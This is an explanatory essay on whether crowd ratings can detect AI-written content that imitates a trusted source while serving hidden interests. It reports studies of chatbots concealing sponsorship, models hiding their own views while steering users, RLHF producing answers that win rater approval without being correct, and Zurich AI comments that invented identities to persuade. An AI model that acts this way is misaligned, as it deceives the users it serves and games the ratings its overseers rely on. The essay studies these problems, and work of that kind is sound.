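# Can crowd ratings detect AI content that imitates a trusted source but carries different values?

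## What it would mean for a rating to detect misaligned content

A crowd rating combines the judgments of many ordinary users into one score, such as the upvote count on a Reddit comment, the average stars for a book on Amazon, or the thumbs-up tally for a chatbot's answers. Websites use these scores to decide what to show first, readers use them to decide what is worth their time, and AI companies use them to train their models on what people like. These uses work only if bad items tend to get low scores.

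Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can imitate a known author's style at almost no cost, while whoever runs them decides what the text promotes. It is hard to say whether crowd ratings would expose the change in values, partly because "misaligned" can refer to several different faults.

### One column and its possible faults

Suppose a newspaper's money-advice columnist has a loyal following and always puts savers first. A reader asks where to keep $10,000 of emergency savings. The columnist would recommend the best account that allows withdrawals at any time, say one paying 4.2%. But the publisher now has an AI write the column in her voice. The AI version includes her dry jokes and her usual warning to keep three months' expenses within reach, but it recommends an account paying 3.1%, from a bank that gives the publisher a commission for each new customer.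 Everything the column says about that account is true, but it leaves out the better account and the commission. A reader who follows the advice earns about $110 less in interest a year and will probably never find out.

This is value-misaligned content, meaning that it serves ends its readers or the imitated source would reject on reflection, even though it is accurate and well written. Readers and the source may disagree about those ends. Readers who enjoy a gamble, for example, might welcome share tips that would horrify the columnist. Their votes could never expose those tips, because they have no objection to them. At best, a crowd rating can detect a departure from the voters' own values. The savings account is a fairly easy case for the crowd because readers and the columnist want the same thing.

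The words "on reflection" matter because people can like such content until they learn what it is for. In *GenAI Advertising*, Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024) built a chatbot that slipped product placements into its answers and gave 179 people tasks such as planning meals or drafting cover letters. Participants used a version with no ads, hidden ads, or ads labeled "Sponsored", running on either GPT-3.5 or GPT-4o, both now long out of date. They scored the chatbot before anyone mentioned advertising. GPT-4o with hidden ads scored highest of the six combinations for credibility, helpfulness, convincingness and relevance. Most people who saw ads noticed the brand names, but fewer took them for advertising, and some thought the links were references. Once they learned about the ads, participants found them manipulative and intrusive. Each group had only about 30 people, so the exact ranking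 deserves little weight, but hidden ads did not sharply lower the scores, at least with GPT-4o.

A fact-checker would pass the savings column, and real models behave similarly when a sponsor is involved. In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) set up 23 language models as flight-booking assistants and encouraged them, without strictly ordering them, to favour airlines that paid a commission. Each model had to recommend a cheap flight or a sponsored one at nearly twice the price. Eighteen of the 23 recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. The models rarely lied about the flights, but some often did not disclose the sponsorship, including GPT-5.1 (89% of the time) and Claude 4.5 Opus (98%). Newer models have since replaced both. The results show how models behave when an operator nudges them, which is also the columnist's situation. Voters have more trouble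 catching this kind of omission than an error because they have to know what is missing.

AI authorship is also a separate matter. A human ghostwriter could have written the same column for the same commission, and an AI could draft an honest one with the columnist's approval. Much of the research on how crowds react to AI writing is about authorship alone. La Cava, Aiello and Tagarelli (2025), in *Machines in the Crowd?*, ran a statistical detector over about nine million long Reddit comments from 2022 to 2024. They compared the scores (upvotes minus downvotes) of comments that were almost certainly machine-written with those of human comments from the same forum and month. The machine-written comments scored about as well, and in a few cases better. So Reddit's voters did not single out AI text, even text that a detector could identify with confidence. The purpose of those comments is a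 different question, and most of them may have been harmless.

Imitating a trusted source means copying its style, using its name, or both. The AI column does both. A forum post with the columnist's jokes under a new username would copy only her style. A name can also be used without the style. Something like this happened to Ben Touati, a freelance writer for ClickOut Media, a company that buys publications and earns money through casino links. Waugh (2026) reported in *Journalist fired by Clickout Media saw robot reporter take over their byline* that AI-written articles kept appearing under Touati's name in the days after the company made him redundant. The articles used his name, whether or not they copied his style. ClickOut says it combines AI-assisted content with human checks and edits.

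People can trust a message because of who seems to have sent it, even before they read it, a shortcut psychologists call the source heuristic. An imitation's style adds to or reduces that trust only if readers know the original well enough to compare, and few reviewers seem to make that comparison. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (Dibia, 2026) examined 863 one- to three-star reviews of Amazon bestsellers to find out why some reviewers suspected AI authorship. Of the 36 accusations that could be classified, only one rested mainly on a departure from the author's usual style. That reviewer had read the author for years and thought that the new book "doesn't read like her at all". Many of these books probably had no author whose style the reviewers knew, so the columnist's loyal readers might be better at noticing an imitation.

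### What the crowd would have to get right

One reader may miss the commission, but a crowd might catch it, because a few of the columnist's thousands of readers will have checked the rates that morning. Pooling judgments does sometimes work. Elmas (2026), in *Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May — For Now*, followed a year of activity on r/RealOrAI, a Reddit community whose members work out together whether images and other visual media are AI-generated. On posts where the submitter knew the answer, the community was right 72% of the time. Pooling also brought out good evidence. Tracing an item to its source made up only 4% of the reasoning in individual comments, but was 4.3 times as prominent in the community's summaries. However, r/RealOrAI members were looking for fakes and explaining their reasons to each other, while the columnist's readers want help with their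 savings and leave only a click.

For those clicks to expose the column, four things have to be true:

1. Readers perceive that the column serves different ends from the columnist's.
2. They mark it down for that, despite the trusted name.
3. Their votes stay informative when they can see how others have voted.
4. A low score points to the column's values and not to something else.

People often notice a problem in a post without voting against it. Krishtul, Shahin and colleagues (2022), in *Human Values Violations in Stack Overflow*, read 2,000 comments on Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions. They found 313 posts that a commenter had accused, in effect, of violating some human value. One commenter complained that spammers could use a highly voted answer to send thousands of unwanted emails. Although someone had publicly pointed out a problem with each of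 these posts, 76.35% had no downvotes. This may be partly because voters lose a point of reputation when they downvote an answer. Some of the downvotes were probably about bad code, so the share of posts downvoted for their values is probably lower than the remaining 24%.

The trusted name and the visible votes both influence readers before they vote. *How Heuristic Credibility Cues Shape Perceived Credibility on Social Media*, a meta-analysis of experiments, estimated that source cues raise credibility by an average of 0.407 standard deviations, and social cues, such as likes, by 0.185. A name therefore seems to sway people about twice as much as a like count. In one experiment in *The persuasive effects of social cues and source effects on misinformation susceptibility*, people even found false headlines less reliable with a like count than without one, whether the count was high or low.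 But a small effect can build up on a site where each vote changes the count the next person sees. Rating an item partly because others did is called herding, and experiments with artificial music markets made it a well-known worry.

The fourth premise is easy to overlook. People give low scores for many reasons, most of them mundane. Dibia had a language model score how prominent each kind of complaint was in the 863 critical reviews, from 1 to 10. Problems such as misleading titles, the wrong audience or bad formatting averaged 5.56, and shallow content and other quality complaints averaged 4.35. Inaccuracy averaged 2.02 and suspected AI authorship 1.36. The scheme had no category for whose interests a book served. A complaint about a misleading title may sometimes reflect an objection to the book's values, but the star rating doesn't show whether it does.

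Suspicion of AI also makes the score harder to interpret. In *The Effects of Perceived AI Use On Content Perceptions* (2024), participants judged human-written texts more harshly when the researchers presented them as AI-written. Such suspicions are often wrong. Two of the accusations in Dibia's sample concerned books from 2018 and 2019, before ChatGPT existed, and Elmas found that r/RealOrAI increasingly mistook real media for AI as the year went on. A column that the columnist wrote herself could therefore lose votes because it sounded too polished.

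Conversely, a book can draw a lot of suspicion that barely lowers its score. The book that drew the most accusations in Dibia's sample, *The ChatGPT Millionaire*, had 4.1 stars from 4,603 reviews. Nine of its 18 critical reviews in the sample complained of AI authorship. Anyone who looked only at the stars would have seen a popular book and missed the suspicion in those reviews.

### How often a low score would be right

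Suppose a site flags any post whose score falls in roughly the bottom tenth. Three numbers determine how useful the flag is. The hit rate is the share of misaligned posts that the site flags, the false-alarm rate is the share of acceptable posts that it flags, and the base rate is the share of all posts that are misaligned.

Suppose 20 of 1,000 posts are misaligned, a base rate of 2%. With a hit rate of 30% and a false-alarm rate of 10%, the site would flag 6 of the 20 misaligned posts and 98 of the 980 acceptable ones. Only 6 of its 104 flags, or about 6%, would be right. These numbers are invented, but the hit rate is higher than any the Stack Overflow voters achieved.

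In general, with hit rate *h*, false-alarm rate *f* and base rate *b*, the share of flags that are right is

$$\frac{hb}{hb + f(1-b)}$$

The same calculation is simpler in odds. Before anyone votes, the odds that a post is misaligned are 20 to 980, or 1 to 49. A flag multiplies those odds by *h*/*f*, which is 3 here, and 3 to 49 is again about 6%. For half of the flags to be right, *h*/*f* would have to be 49. With a hit rate of 30%, that means a false-alarm rate of about 0.6%, or 6 false flags among the 980 acceptable posts. Raising the hit rate alone would not be enough, because even if the site caught all 20 misaligned posts, 17% of its flags would be right if the false alarms stayed the same.

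The base rate matters just as much. Commenters had accused about 16% of the posts that Krishtul and colleagues examined. At that base rate, with a 30% hit rate and a 10% false-alarm rate, 36% of flags would be correct. So a low score is stronger evidence of covert advertising on a site where it is common than on one where it is rare.

A flag that is right 6% of the time is still somewhat useful. A moderator who read all 104 flagged posts would find misaligned ones at nearly three times the rate of a moderator who read posts at random. But 14 of the 896 unflagged posts are also misaligned, so the absence of a flag lowers the chance of misalignment only from 2% to 1.6%.

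All of this assumes that readers tend to rate misaligned posts lower than acceptable ones. If readers instead like the imitation more than the average post, as Tang and colleagues' participants liked GPT-4o with hidden ads, imitations will usually land in the bottom tenth less often than other posts do. (They could still land there often if their quality varied wildly, but a competent imitator would avoid that.) If the hit rate is 5% and the false-alarm rate stays at 10%, the site flags 1 misaligned post and 98 acceptable ones, so a flag is right about 1% of the time. That is half the base rate, so a low score makes a post less likely to be misaligned.

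The site would gain almost nothing by reversing the rule and suspecting the posts that people like. Of the 901 posts that escape a flag, 19 are misaligned, which is 2.1%, against 2% for a post picked at random. Collecting more votes wouldn't help either. It would measure more precisely how much readers like a post, which in this case is a misleading sign of whether the post is misaligned.

### Ratings as training data

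A misleading score can do more damage when a developer trains a model on it. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate or compare a language model's outputs. Because asking a person about every output would cost too much, the developer trains a second model, the reward model, to predict those ratings. The developer then adjusts the language model so that its outputs score highly with the reward model. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes what the developer wants, what human raters approve of, and the training reward that stands in for their approval. Training directly optimizes only the reward. In the columnist's case, the goal is advice that serves savers, but raters approve of a column that they enjoy and trust. If the hidden commission doesn't lower their approval, nothing in the reward discourages it.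 Wen and colleagues tested factual correctness and found that RLHF made people approve of a model's answers more often, although the answers were hardly any more likely to be correct. Developers can also train reward models on ordinary upvotes, and the weaknesses of those votes then carry over into the reward.

### The missing experiment

No published experiment seems to combine an imitation of a trusted source, a difference in values and votes that later readers can see. *Who are you?* (2026) tested whether an AI could pass for an author in text chats with his friends, but nobody voted on the messages. *AI Credibility Signals Outrank Institutions and Engagement in Shaping News Perception* (Hoq, Facciani and Weninger, 2025) tested how institutional sources, likes and shares, and AI credibility scores affected 1,000 people's view of political news, but it involved no imitation. The nearest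 thing to a field test was an unauthorised experiment described in Willison's *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments*. A University of Zurich team spent four months posting undisclosed AI comments from dozens of accounts on r/changemyview, a Reddit debating forum. Real users could vote on the comments, but the team was testing whether AI could change people's minds, not whether it could pass for a source they already trusted.

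Any answer therefore has to combine separate lines of evidence, and the inferences that connect them are a weak point. Readers who can spot an imitation in a test without distractions might miss it when the page shows a familiar name and 400 upvotes.

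## Whether readers can recognise an imitation and notice its values

A reader of the savings column could notice that the columnist didn't write it, or that it recommends a worse account than she would have. Ratings can reveal the column's values only if readers notice the worse account. But most research tests whether people can tell who wrote something, and a good result there doesn't show that they would notice a difference in values.

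A reader may recognise an imitation without noticing that its values differ, or notice the effect of those values without recognising the imitation. A subscriber of fifteen years might feel that the jokes now come a little too regularly and decide that a machine wrote the column, yet still open the 3.1% account because the advice sounds sensible. Another subscriber, who never doubts the byline, might have compared savings rates that morning and seen that the column passed over an account paying 4.2%. He wrongly concludes that the columnist has become careless or taken money, but his downvote is the useful one because it reflects a real fault in the advice. The first subscriber's suspicion would help if it led her to check the rates, but an odd joke doesn't show her which part of the advice to check.

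### Recognising a particular writer

In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) had AI models and writers from American master's programmes in creative writing imitate the same 50 prize-winning authors, including Margaret Atwood and Salman Rushdie. Readers saw a human imitation and an AI imitation side by side, each at most 450 words long, without knowing which was which. They chose which was closer to the author's style and which was better written. Twenty-eight of the readers had the same training as the writers, and 516 were college-educated people recruited online.

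At first the models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) received the same instructions as the human writers. The expert readers strongly preferred the human imitations for both style and quality. The general readers had no clear preference on style, but they liked the AI's prose better. They also hardly agreed with each other about style, scoring 0.10 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.58 among the experts. So some readers could tell a weak imitation from a good one, but a score that pooled them with a much larger number of general readers would mostly have reflected the general readers' taste.

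For 30 of the authors, the researchers fine-tuned ChatGPT on the author's complete works. After that, even the experts picked the AI version as closer to the author's style an estimated 74% of the time, and general readers picked it 80% of the time. The median cost was $81 per author, which a publisher with a columnist's archive could probably afford, and the size of an author's output made little difference to the result. But readers compared the AI only with trained professionals imitating the author, never with the author's own work. The AI was the better imitator, but a long-time subscriber might still notice that its writing differed from the author's.

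Cheaper methods work less well. Gupta and Ishihara (2026), in *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?*, gave six models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, samples of 100 people's Amazon reviews and asked for new reviews in the same style. Software judged the results. It turned each text into a vector, a list of numbers that summarises the writing style, and measured the cosine distance between the vectors *a* and *b* of the sample and the imitation:

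$$\text{distance} = 1 - \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a \rVert \, \lVert b \rVert}$$

Two real reviews by the same person were 0.197 apart on average, compared with 0.371 for two by different people. An imitation passed if it came within 0.265 of the sample. Most models struggled to do this. Gemini 3 Pro did best, but it copied sentences and phrases from the samples far more than human reviewers repeat themselves. People whose own reviews were consistent in style were easier to imitate, which suggests that a columnist with a signature joke and a standing warning about emergency savings may be too.

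An imitation that fails the software's cosine-distance test can still convince readers. In 2024 Herbold and colleagues had AI models answer questions from a British political debate programme in the voices of politicians and other public figures. Members of the public judged the AI's answers more authentic than the ones those people had actually given. Perhaps people imagine that politicians speak more tidily than they do.

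Telling AI writing from human writing should be easier, because a reader can do it without knowing the supposed author. Garcia, Qian and Palminteri (2026), in *A moral Turing test*, showed participants short justifications for decisions in 60 scenarios, from trivial choices to dilemmas such as whether to push someone off a footbridge to save five others. Some justifications came from people and some from two models in the GPT-3.5 family, now several generations old. Participants, who were paid a few pence for each correct guess, identified the source 64% of the time when the AI was the older model and 71% when it was the newer one, which was more pedantic. When the researchers had GPT-3.5 shorten the older model's answers and add typos, accuracy fell but stayed above chance.

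Participants also reported whether they agreed with each decision and its justification, so the experiment measured reactions to authorship and to values on the same texts. Length, typos and the use of "I" affected whether people thought a human had written a text, but had almost no bearing on agreement. Learning to spot typo-free prose would therefore help readers guess the source but not judge the argument. Disagreement was associated with words about costs and benefits, such as "lives" and "save", though this may be partly because those words were common in the dilemmas where people rejected the proposed action anyway.

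### Whether people credit what they like to a human

If readers tend to assume that a person wrote the texts they enjoy, they would mostly recognise the imitations they dislike, and the popular ones would escape suspicion. *Beauty Is Human* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) examines this with a large dataset, although most of it concerns pictures. In 2024 the blog Astral Codex Ten posted 50 pictures, 26 of them AI-generated, and asked readers which ones a human had made. The 11,123 participants made 542,208 judgments, and the median participant got 60% right. At the end, participants also named their favourite picture.

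People called their own favourite human-made 76.6% of the time. Other participants called the same pictures human-made 54.6% of the time. To rule out the possibility that fans simply say "human" a lot, or that popular pictures look human to everyone, Chen and colleagues fitted the model

$$\text{JudgedHuman}_{ij} = \beta\,\text{Favourite}_{ij} + \alpha_i + \gamma_j + \varepsilon_{ij}$$

The left side is 1 if person *i* judged picture *j* human-made and 0 otherwise. The term α accounts for how readily that person judges pictures human-made, γ accounts for how human-made the picture looks to people in general, and ε is the remaining variation. The coefficient β is the extra chance that a person judges a picture human-made when it is their favourite. It was 22.1 percentage points, was positive for all 50 pictures, and was about the same for AI-made and human-made favourites.

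This does not show that liking a picture makes people credit it to a human. Participants named their favourite last, so they may have chosen it from the pictures they had already judged to be human-made. Chen and colleagues therefore reanalysed an older experiment in which 230 people rated each of ten poems before guessing its author. Each extra point on a seven-point quality scale was associated with a rise of 11.5 percentage points in the chance of a "human" verdict. Asking for the rating first helps, but a reader can still decide halfway through a poem that a person wrote it and rate it accordingly. In another part of the experiment, people rated poems higher when told that named poets had written them. Belief about the author does affect ratings, then, and the influence could easily run from belief to liking, or in both directions.

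Whatever the cause, the people who most liked an AI-made picture were the most likely to miss that it was AI. They wrongly thought it human-made 68% of the time, against 46% for everyone else who judged the same pictures. Ratings were even less help with the poems. Readers rated the AI poems higher for quality than the human ones, at an average of 5.30 against 4.18, and attributed 61% of the AI poems to humans but only 55% of the human ones. Using low ratings to pick out the AI poems in that set would have been less accurate than guessing.

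Disliking AI art did little to stop participants from mistaking it for human work. Those with the lowest opinion of it were the most accurate group overall, at 63.9%, but when their favourite picture was AI-made, there was an 80% chance that they believed a human had made it. The exact figures may not apply elsewhere, because the organiser had removed pictures with obvious defects and the participants were readers of one blog. People might similarly assume that advice they enjoy comes from someone honest, but these studies tested only judgements of authorship and did not involve advice.

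### Noticing what a text is for

The most direct evidence on hidden purposes comes from a shopping experiment. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 frequent e-book readers to choose a Kindle book from a real catalogue. Some used a search engine, and others talked to a chatbot that ran on one of five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. The researchers had secretly designated a random fifth of the books as sponsored and promoted them in five ways.

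| How the shop promoted sponsored books | Participants who chose one | Average detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine ranked them near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot listed them first, with neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade and to hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

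Participants first said whether they had noticed any bias. Those who had then named the books they thought the system favoured, and their detection score was the share of those books that were sponsored. Everyone else scored zero. The score therefore doesn't measure how many of the sponsored books people spotted. With the openly persuasive chatbot, 22.3% of people noticed a bias, and 80.1% of the books they named were sponsored, so the average score was 17.9%. The scores are low mainly because few people noticed any bias.

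Hiding the sales pitch cut the share who noticed to 14.6%, but also made the pitch less effective. The low score with labels may be partly due to the question, since people might not call a labelled advert biased. The columnist's imitator doesn't need a sales pitch, because the column works mostly by selection. The shop did the same in the first two rows, where detection scores were close to zero. Selection by itself barely changed what people bought, but those shoppers could see other books, whereas the column mentions only one account.

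Participants who used any of the chatbots, including the one that covertly promoted sponsored books, rated their experience higher than people who used the search engine, though they may just have enjoyed the conversation. A company relying on satisfaction scores would have concluded that the chatbot was an improvement. After the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, the share of people who preferred their chosen book to a dollar in cash fell by about 5 points in each of the persuasion groups, so some of them did mind. Most of those who had wanted the book still wanted it. The sponsored books were a random selection, so there was usually nothing wrong with them, whereas a saver who compares rates will find something wrong with the 3.1% account.

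Readers also overlook political slant. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes two experiments by Williams-Ceci and colleagues in which 2,582 people wrote short essays, many of them with an AI assistant that suggested how to continue. The researchers set the assistant to favour one side, such as support for standardised testing in schools. In the testing experiment, people who used the assistant ended up nearly half a point closer to the favoured position, on a five-point scale, than people who wrote alone. This happened even among the 30% or so who accepted none of its words. Across the experiments, most people who saw the slanted suggestions called them reasonable and balanced, and denied being influenced by them. A warning beforehand made no difference to the shift.

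These people were not being careless, and *Reactive Writers* (2026), a study of how people write with an opinionated assistant, suggests why careful reading doesn't help much. It reports that participants accepted only ideas they agreed with. But the assistant chose which ideas they saw, so they could vet each suggestion and still end up with a one-sided essay. Similarly, every sentence in the savings column is true, so a reader who checks each one can still miss that the column is one-sided.

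People who notice a distortion may also not hold it against the text. Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, had 2,939 people write paragraphs about their political opinions with and without AI help. Over 11,000 readers then judged the writers from their paragraphs. With AI help, the writers came across as more opinionated, competent and privileged. The writers objected to many of these distortions but still preferred the AI-assisted versions, even after learning about the distortions. They were in roughly the columnist's position, since AI-written text was representing them slightly inaccurately. They knew better than any reader what they had meant to say, so it would be surprising if strangers were stricter about such distortions.

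The evidence is mixed on whether recognising a slant weakens its effect. In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) had 299 American Democrats and Republicans divide a city's budget after talking to a chatbot that was secretly liberal, conservative or neutral. Democrats who talked to the conservative one moved an average of 5.7 percentage points of the budget out of education and 5.5 points into services for veterans. Participants who recognised the bias were influenced no less than the others. That comparison is only correlational, because the researchers could not randomly assign people to notice the bias, and the chatbot was GPT-3.5, an old model. By contrast, *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports that a chatbot persuades people less when they think it is biased. If Fisher and colleagues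 are right, a reader could spot the column's preference for a particular bank and still think the account was a decent choice.

Sometimes one reader simply doesn't have enough to go on. Pradhan, Fore and colleagues (2026), in *Advising or Convincing?*, put 220 contested questions to six models, on subjects from student debt to wedding etiquette. They first forced each model to pick a side, which they treated as its own position. Then, in fresh conversations, a user who leaned one way or the other asked for help thinking the question through. Two AI judges scored each reply from −4 to +4, where a positive score meant that it favoured the model's own side. Call the score *s*₁ when the user already leaned towards the model's side and *s*₂ when the user leaned against it. The influence of the model's own position, *m*, and the influence of the user's, *d*, are then

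$$m = \frac{s_1 + s_2}{2}, \qquad d = \frac{s_1 - s_2}{2}$$

A model that scores +3 both times has *m* = 3 and *d* = 0, which means it favours the same side whoever the user is. A model that scores +3 and −3 has *m* = 0 and *d* = 3, which means it agrees with each user. A user who leans towards the +3 side gets a +3 reply from both models, so they would need to see a reply to someone who disagreed with them to tell the models apart.

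The models' replies criticised the user's position one-sidedly 46% of the time when it differed from the model's own, and 16% of the time when the two matched. Of the replies that criticised the user's position, 85% did not mention that the model had a view. Claude Sonnet 5 disclosed a view in 42% of such replies and Grok 4.6 in 1%. No human readers took part, so the results are evidence of how much there is to notice, not of how many people would notice it. Bias would be similarly hard to notice in a savings column, where one mediocre recommendation could be an oversight. Readers would need to see a run of columns that always favour banks which pay commission before they had reason to suspect anything worse.

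Readers react to values stated openly in a text, as they did to the talk of lives saved in the moral dilemmas. Subscribers would be furious if the AI column argued that the publisher's revenue mattered more than the reader's interest. Values are harder to notice when they affect only what a text includes and leaves out, and an imitator with something to hide will prefer to work that way.

### What has slipped past real forums

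The University of Zurich team posted more than 1,500 AI comments on r/changemyview between November 2024 and March 2025. AI models wrote sixteen candidate replies to each post, another model ranked them in a tournament, and the team posted the winner after a random delay. For some replies, the system guessed the user's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics from their posting history, then tailored the argument to them. Users on the forum award a "delta" to a comment that changes their mind. According to public reports, each AI account earned between 6 and 12 deltas.

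The community doesn't seem to have uncovered the experiment. The researchers told the moderators about it on March 17, 2025, after it had ended, and the moderators told users on April 26. Some users may have suspected the accounts before then, but their suspicions didn't stop the accounts from posting.

With Reddit's permission, the moderators released an archive of the comments. In *How Far Did They Go?*, Jaidka and Ahmed (2026) used a language model to code the tactics in 1,532 of them. They checked 100 of the identity codes by hand and found no systematic errors. In 42.9% of the comments, the AI claimed an identity of its own, such as a profession or a past trauma. In 46.1% it referred to a group that the user or others belonged to, and 67.2% did at least one of the two. Nearly two thirds appealed to personal experience, which the AI did not have. Human commenters on the forum make far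 fewer claims to authority, and most of their counter-arguments contain none. Software could therefore measure afterwards how the AI comments differed as a group from human ones, even though users reading them one at a time did not identify them as AI.

The comments imitated kinds of people whom readers trust on a subject, such as a counsellor who has treated patients or a survivor who was there, rather than a particular trusted author. Users plainly failed to recognise that a bot had written them. Whether users also missed a difference in values depends on whether one judges the comments by their arguments or their purpose. The comments mostly disagreed with whatever the user had posted, so they promoted no single cause, and a user who examined the arguments would have found no agenda in them. But their purpose was to test persuasion on people who had not consented, using invented biographies,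 on a forum that prohibits undisclosed bots. Users were angry when they found out, so the comments count as value-misaligned, even though their arguments did not reveal that purpose.

In an older case from 2020, Liam Porr, a student at the University of California, Berkeley, used GPT-3 to write self-help posts for a blog under an invented name. One post, which gave harmless advice about productivity, reached the top of Hacker News, a technology forum that ranks links by votes. Its success showed that votes don't always filter out machine-written text, but the advice had no hidden purpose for voters to notice, so the case is only about authorship.

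### Readers who use AI a lot

Some people are very good at spotting AI text. In 2025 Jenna Russell, Marzena Karpinska and Mohit Iyyer asked people who often used ChatGPT for writing to judge whether each of 300 non-fiction articles was written by a human or an AI. The majority vote of five such readers was wrong about only one article. That is far better than the 64% and 71% in the moral Turing test, and a good reason not to conclude that AI text is undetectable. Full-length articles contain more evidence than a two-line justification, and these readers knew what to look for.

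Familiarity also helped with pictures, though less dramatically. In Chen and colleagues' data, people who regularly made or critiqued AI images were right 64.9% of the time, against 58.1% for people with almost no experience. They were also somewhat less inclined to think their favourite picture was made by a human. This tendency fell to 7.4 points among the 63 participants who called AI art their job or greatest passion, though the estimate is rough because the group is so small. Accuracy seems to depend on practice rather than enthusiasm. *Learning to detect AI texts and learning the limits* reports no consistent link between people's attitudes to AI and their skill at identifying its writing. In one group, people who preferred to avoid AI for important writing did slightly better.

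The skill probably doesn't extend to noticing values. The readers in Russell and her colleagues' study relied heavily on typical AI vocabulary, and also on qualities such as formality and originality. Readers using those cues would flag an honest AI draft but miss the work of a human ghostwriter working for the commission. To spot the problem with the 3.1% account, they would need to know about savings accounts, which using ChatGPT every day doesn't teach.

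Familiarity with AI might still make people more cautious about what it recommends. Fisher and colleagues found that participants who said they knew more about AI were less swayed by the biased chatbots, but the correlation was weak. Those participants also knew they were talking to an AI. A subscriber who thinks she is reading her favourite columnist has no reason to apply the same caution. Nobody seems to have tested whether people who are very good at identifying AI text are also better at noticing whose interests a text serves.

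Readers who notice would probably be a minority, but a minority can still lower the score. Suppose 90% of subscribers normally give the column a thumbs-up, and a share *f* of them notice the poor recommendation and vote it down, while the rest vote as usual. Approval then falls to 0.9 × (1 − *f*). If 14.6% notice, as with the covert chatbot salesman, approval falls from 90% to about 77%, which might prompt the publisher to investigate. If 3% notice, which is nearer to the detection scores for silent placement, it falls to about 87%, a drop that a weak joke in the column could also cause. Both figures assume that every reader who notices is willing to vote down a columnist they have trusted for years.

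## How a trusted name changes the rating

A subscriber who sees that the column has passed over a better account could conclude that the columnist has let savers down, and vote against the column. Or she could assume that someone who has given good advice for fifteen years must have a reason, perhaps that the other bank is hard to deal with, and give the column her usual thumbs-up. Since the middle of the last century, psychologists have studied how much a name affects such judgements, mostly by putting different names on the same text.

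### The same article under two names

Hovland and Weiss (1951), in *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness*, gave students in a Yale history course four short articles on current questions, such as whether anyone could yet build an atomic submarine. Each article ended with the name of its supposed author or publication. Some students read the submarine article attributed to the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, whom 94% of the class considered trustworthy. Others read the same article attributed to *Pravda*, the Soviet party newspaper, which 1% considered trustworthy.

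The students then judged whether each author had presented the facts fairly and whether the facts justified the conclusion. Pooled across topics and students, they judged articles fair 66% of the time under a trusted name and 55% under a distrusted one. They judged the conclusion justified 58% and 42% of the time, respectively. Yet they did about equally well in a quiz on the articles' facts whoever the supposed author was, so a difference in how well they took in the facts doesn't explain the gap in their judgements.

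The name also affected how many students an article persuaded, but four weeks later that difference had almost vanished. Hovland and Weiss suggest that students had stopped connecting what they read with who wrote it. This fading doesn't help a crowd rating much, because people tend to vote soon after reading, while they can still see the name.

The experiment had no version without a named source, so we can't tell whether Oppenheimer's name raised the ratings or *Pravda*'s lowered them. Hovland and Weiss also chose sources that could plausibly have argued either side. The savings column is similar, since an adviser might have honest reasons to recommend the 3.1% account. Neither example covers an imitation that argues for something the author had opposed all her life.

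### Careless and careful readers

Chaiken (1980), in *Heuristic Versus Systematic Information Processing*, distinguished two ways of judging a message. In systematic processing, people work through the arguments, while in heuristic processing they apply a simple rule, such as "experts are usually right." The source heuristic is one such rule. Another is the consensus heuristic, by which people reject a message because others seem to disapprove of it.

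In one of Chaiken's experiments, 80 Toronto students read a proposal to divide the university year into three terms. Some read five arguments from an administrator who had been rude about them and their city. Others read one argument from an administrator who had praised both. When the change was years away, the likeable administrator's single argument moved students 4.68 points on a 15-point scale, while the rude administrator's five arguments moved them 2.18. When the change could come soon, the five arguments moved students slightly more than the single one (3.73 points versus 2.78), but that difference could easily be chance. Chaiken's other experiment pointed the same way, but it gave only statistically weak evidence that personal stakes changed the effect of either the source or the arguments.

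Chaiken and Ledgerwood (2012), in *A Theory of Heuristic and Systematic Information Processing*, explain the choice between the two modes in terms of confidence. People think until they are as confident as the occasion requires, and a trusted name gives them some of that confidence with no effort. They need very little confidence to click a thumbs-up and more to move $10,000, so a subscriber might compare rates before she opens the account but not before she votes. If she votes as soon as she finishes the column, the score won't reflect anything she discovers later.

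*Heuristic processing can bias systematic processing* (1994), by Chaiken and Durairaj Maheswaran, tested whether careful readers see past a trusted name. Participants read a favourable description of an imaginary answering machine, the XT-100. It supposedly came from either *Consumer Reports*, a magazine that tests products independently, or a promotional pamphlet by the discount chain Kmart. The arguments were strong, weak or an ambiguous mixture. To make the task seem important to some participants, the researchers told them that they belonged to a small group whose opinions would count heavily, and that the machine would be sold in their area. They told the others that their individual opinions hardly mattered and that the machine would be sold elsewhere.

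| Stakes | Description of the machine | What shaped opinions of it |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Any | The source alone |
| High | Clearly weak from *Consumer Reports*, or clearly strong from Kmart | The arguments alone |
| High | Clearly strong from *Consumer Reports*, or clearly weak from Kmart | The source and the arguments, separately |
| High | Ambiguous | Both, and the source also coloured what people thought of the arguments |

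Participants also listed the thoughts they'd had about the description. When it was ambiguous and the stakes were high, people who thought it came from *Consumer Reports* had more favourable thoughts, which improved their opinion of the machine. The name therefore also influenced people through their careful thinking about the text. *The role of mood and message ambiguity* (1994) reports that when a message was ambiguous, a credible source influenced sad students more than happy ones. This fits the *Consumer Reports* result, since sad people are often thought to read more carefully, but it was only a preliminary test.

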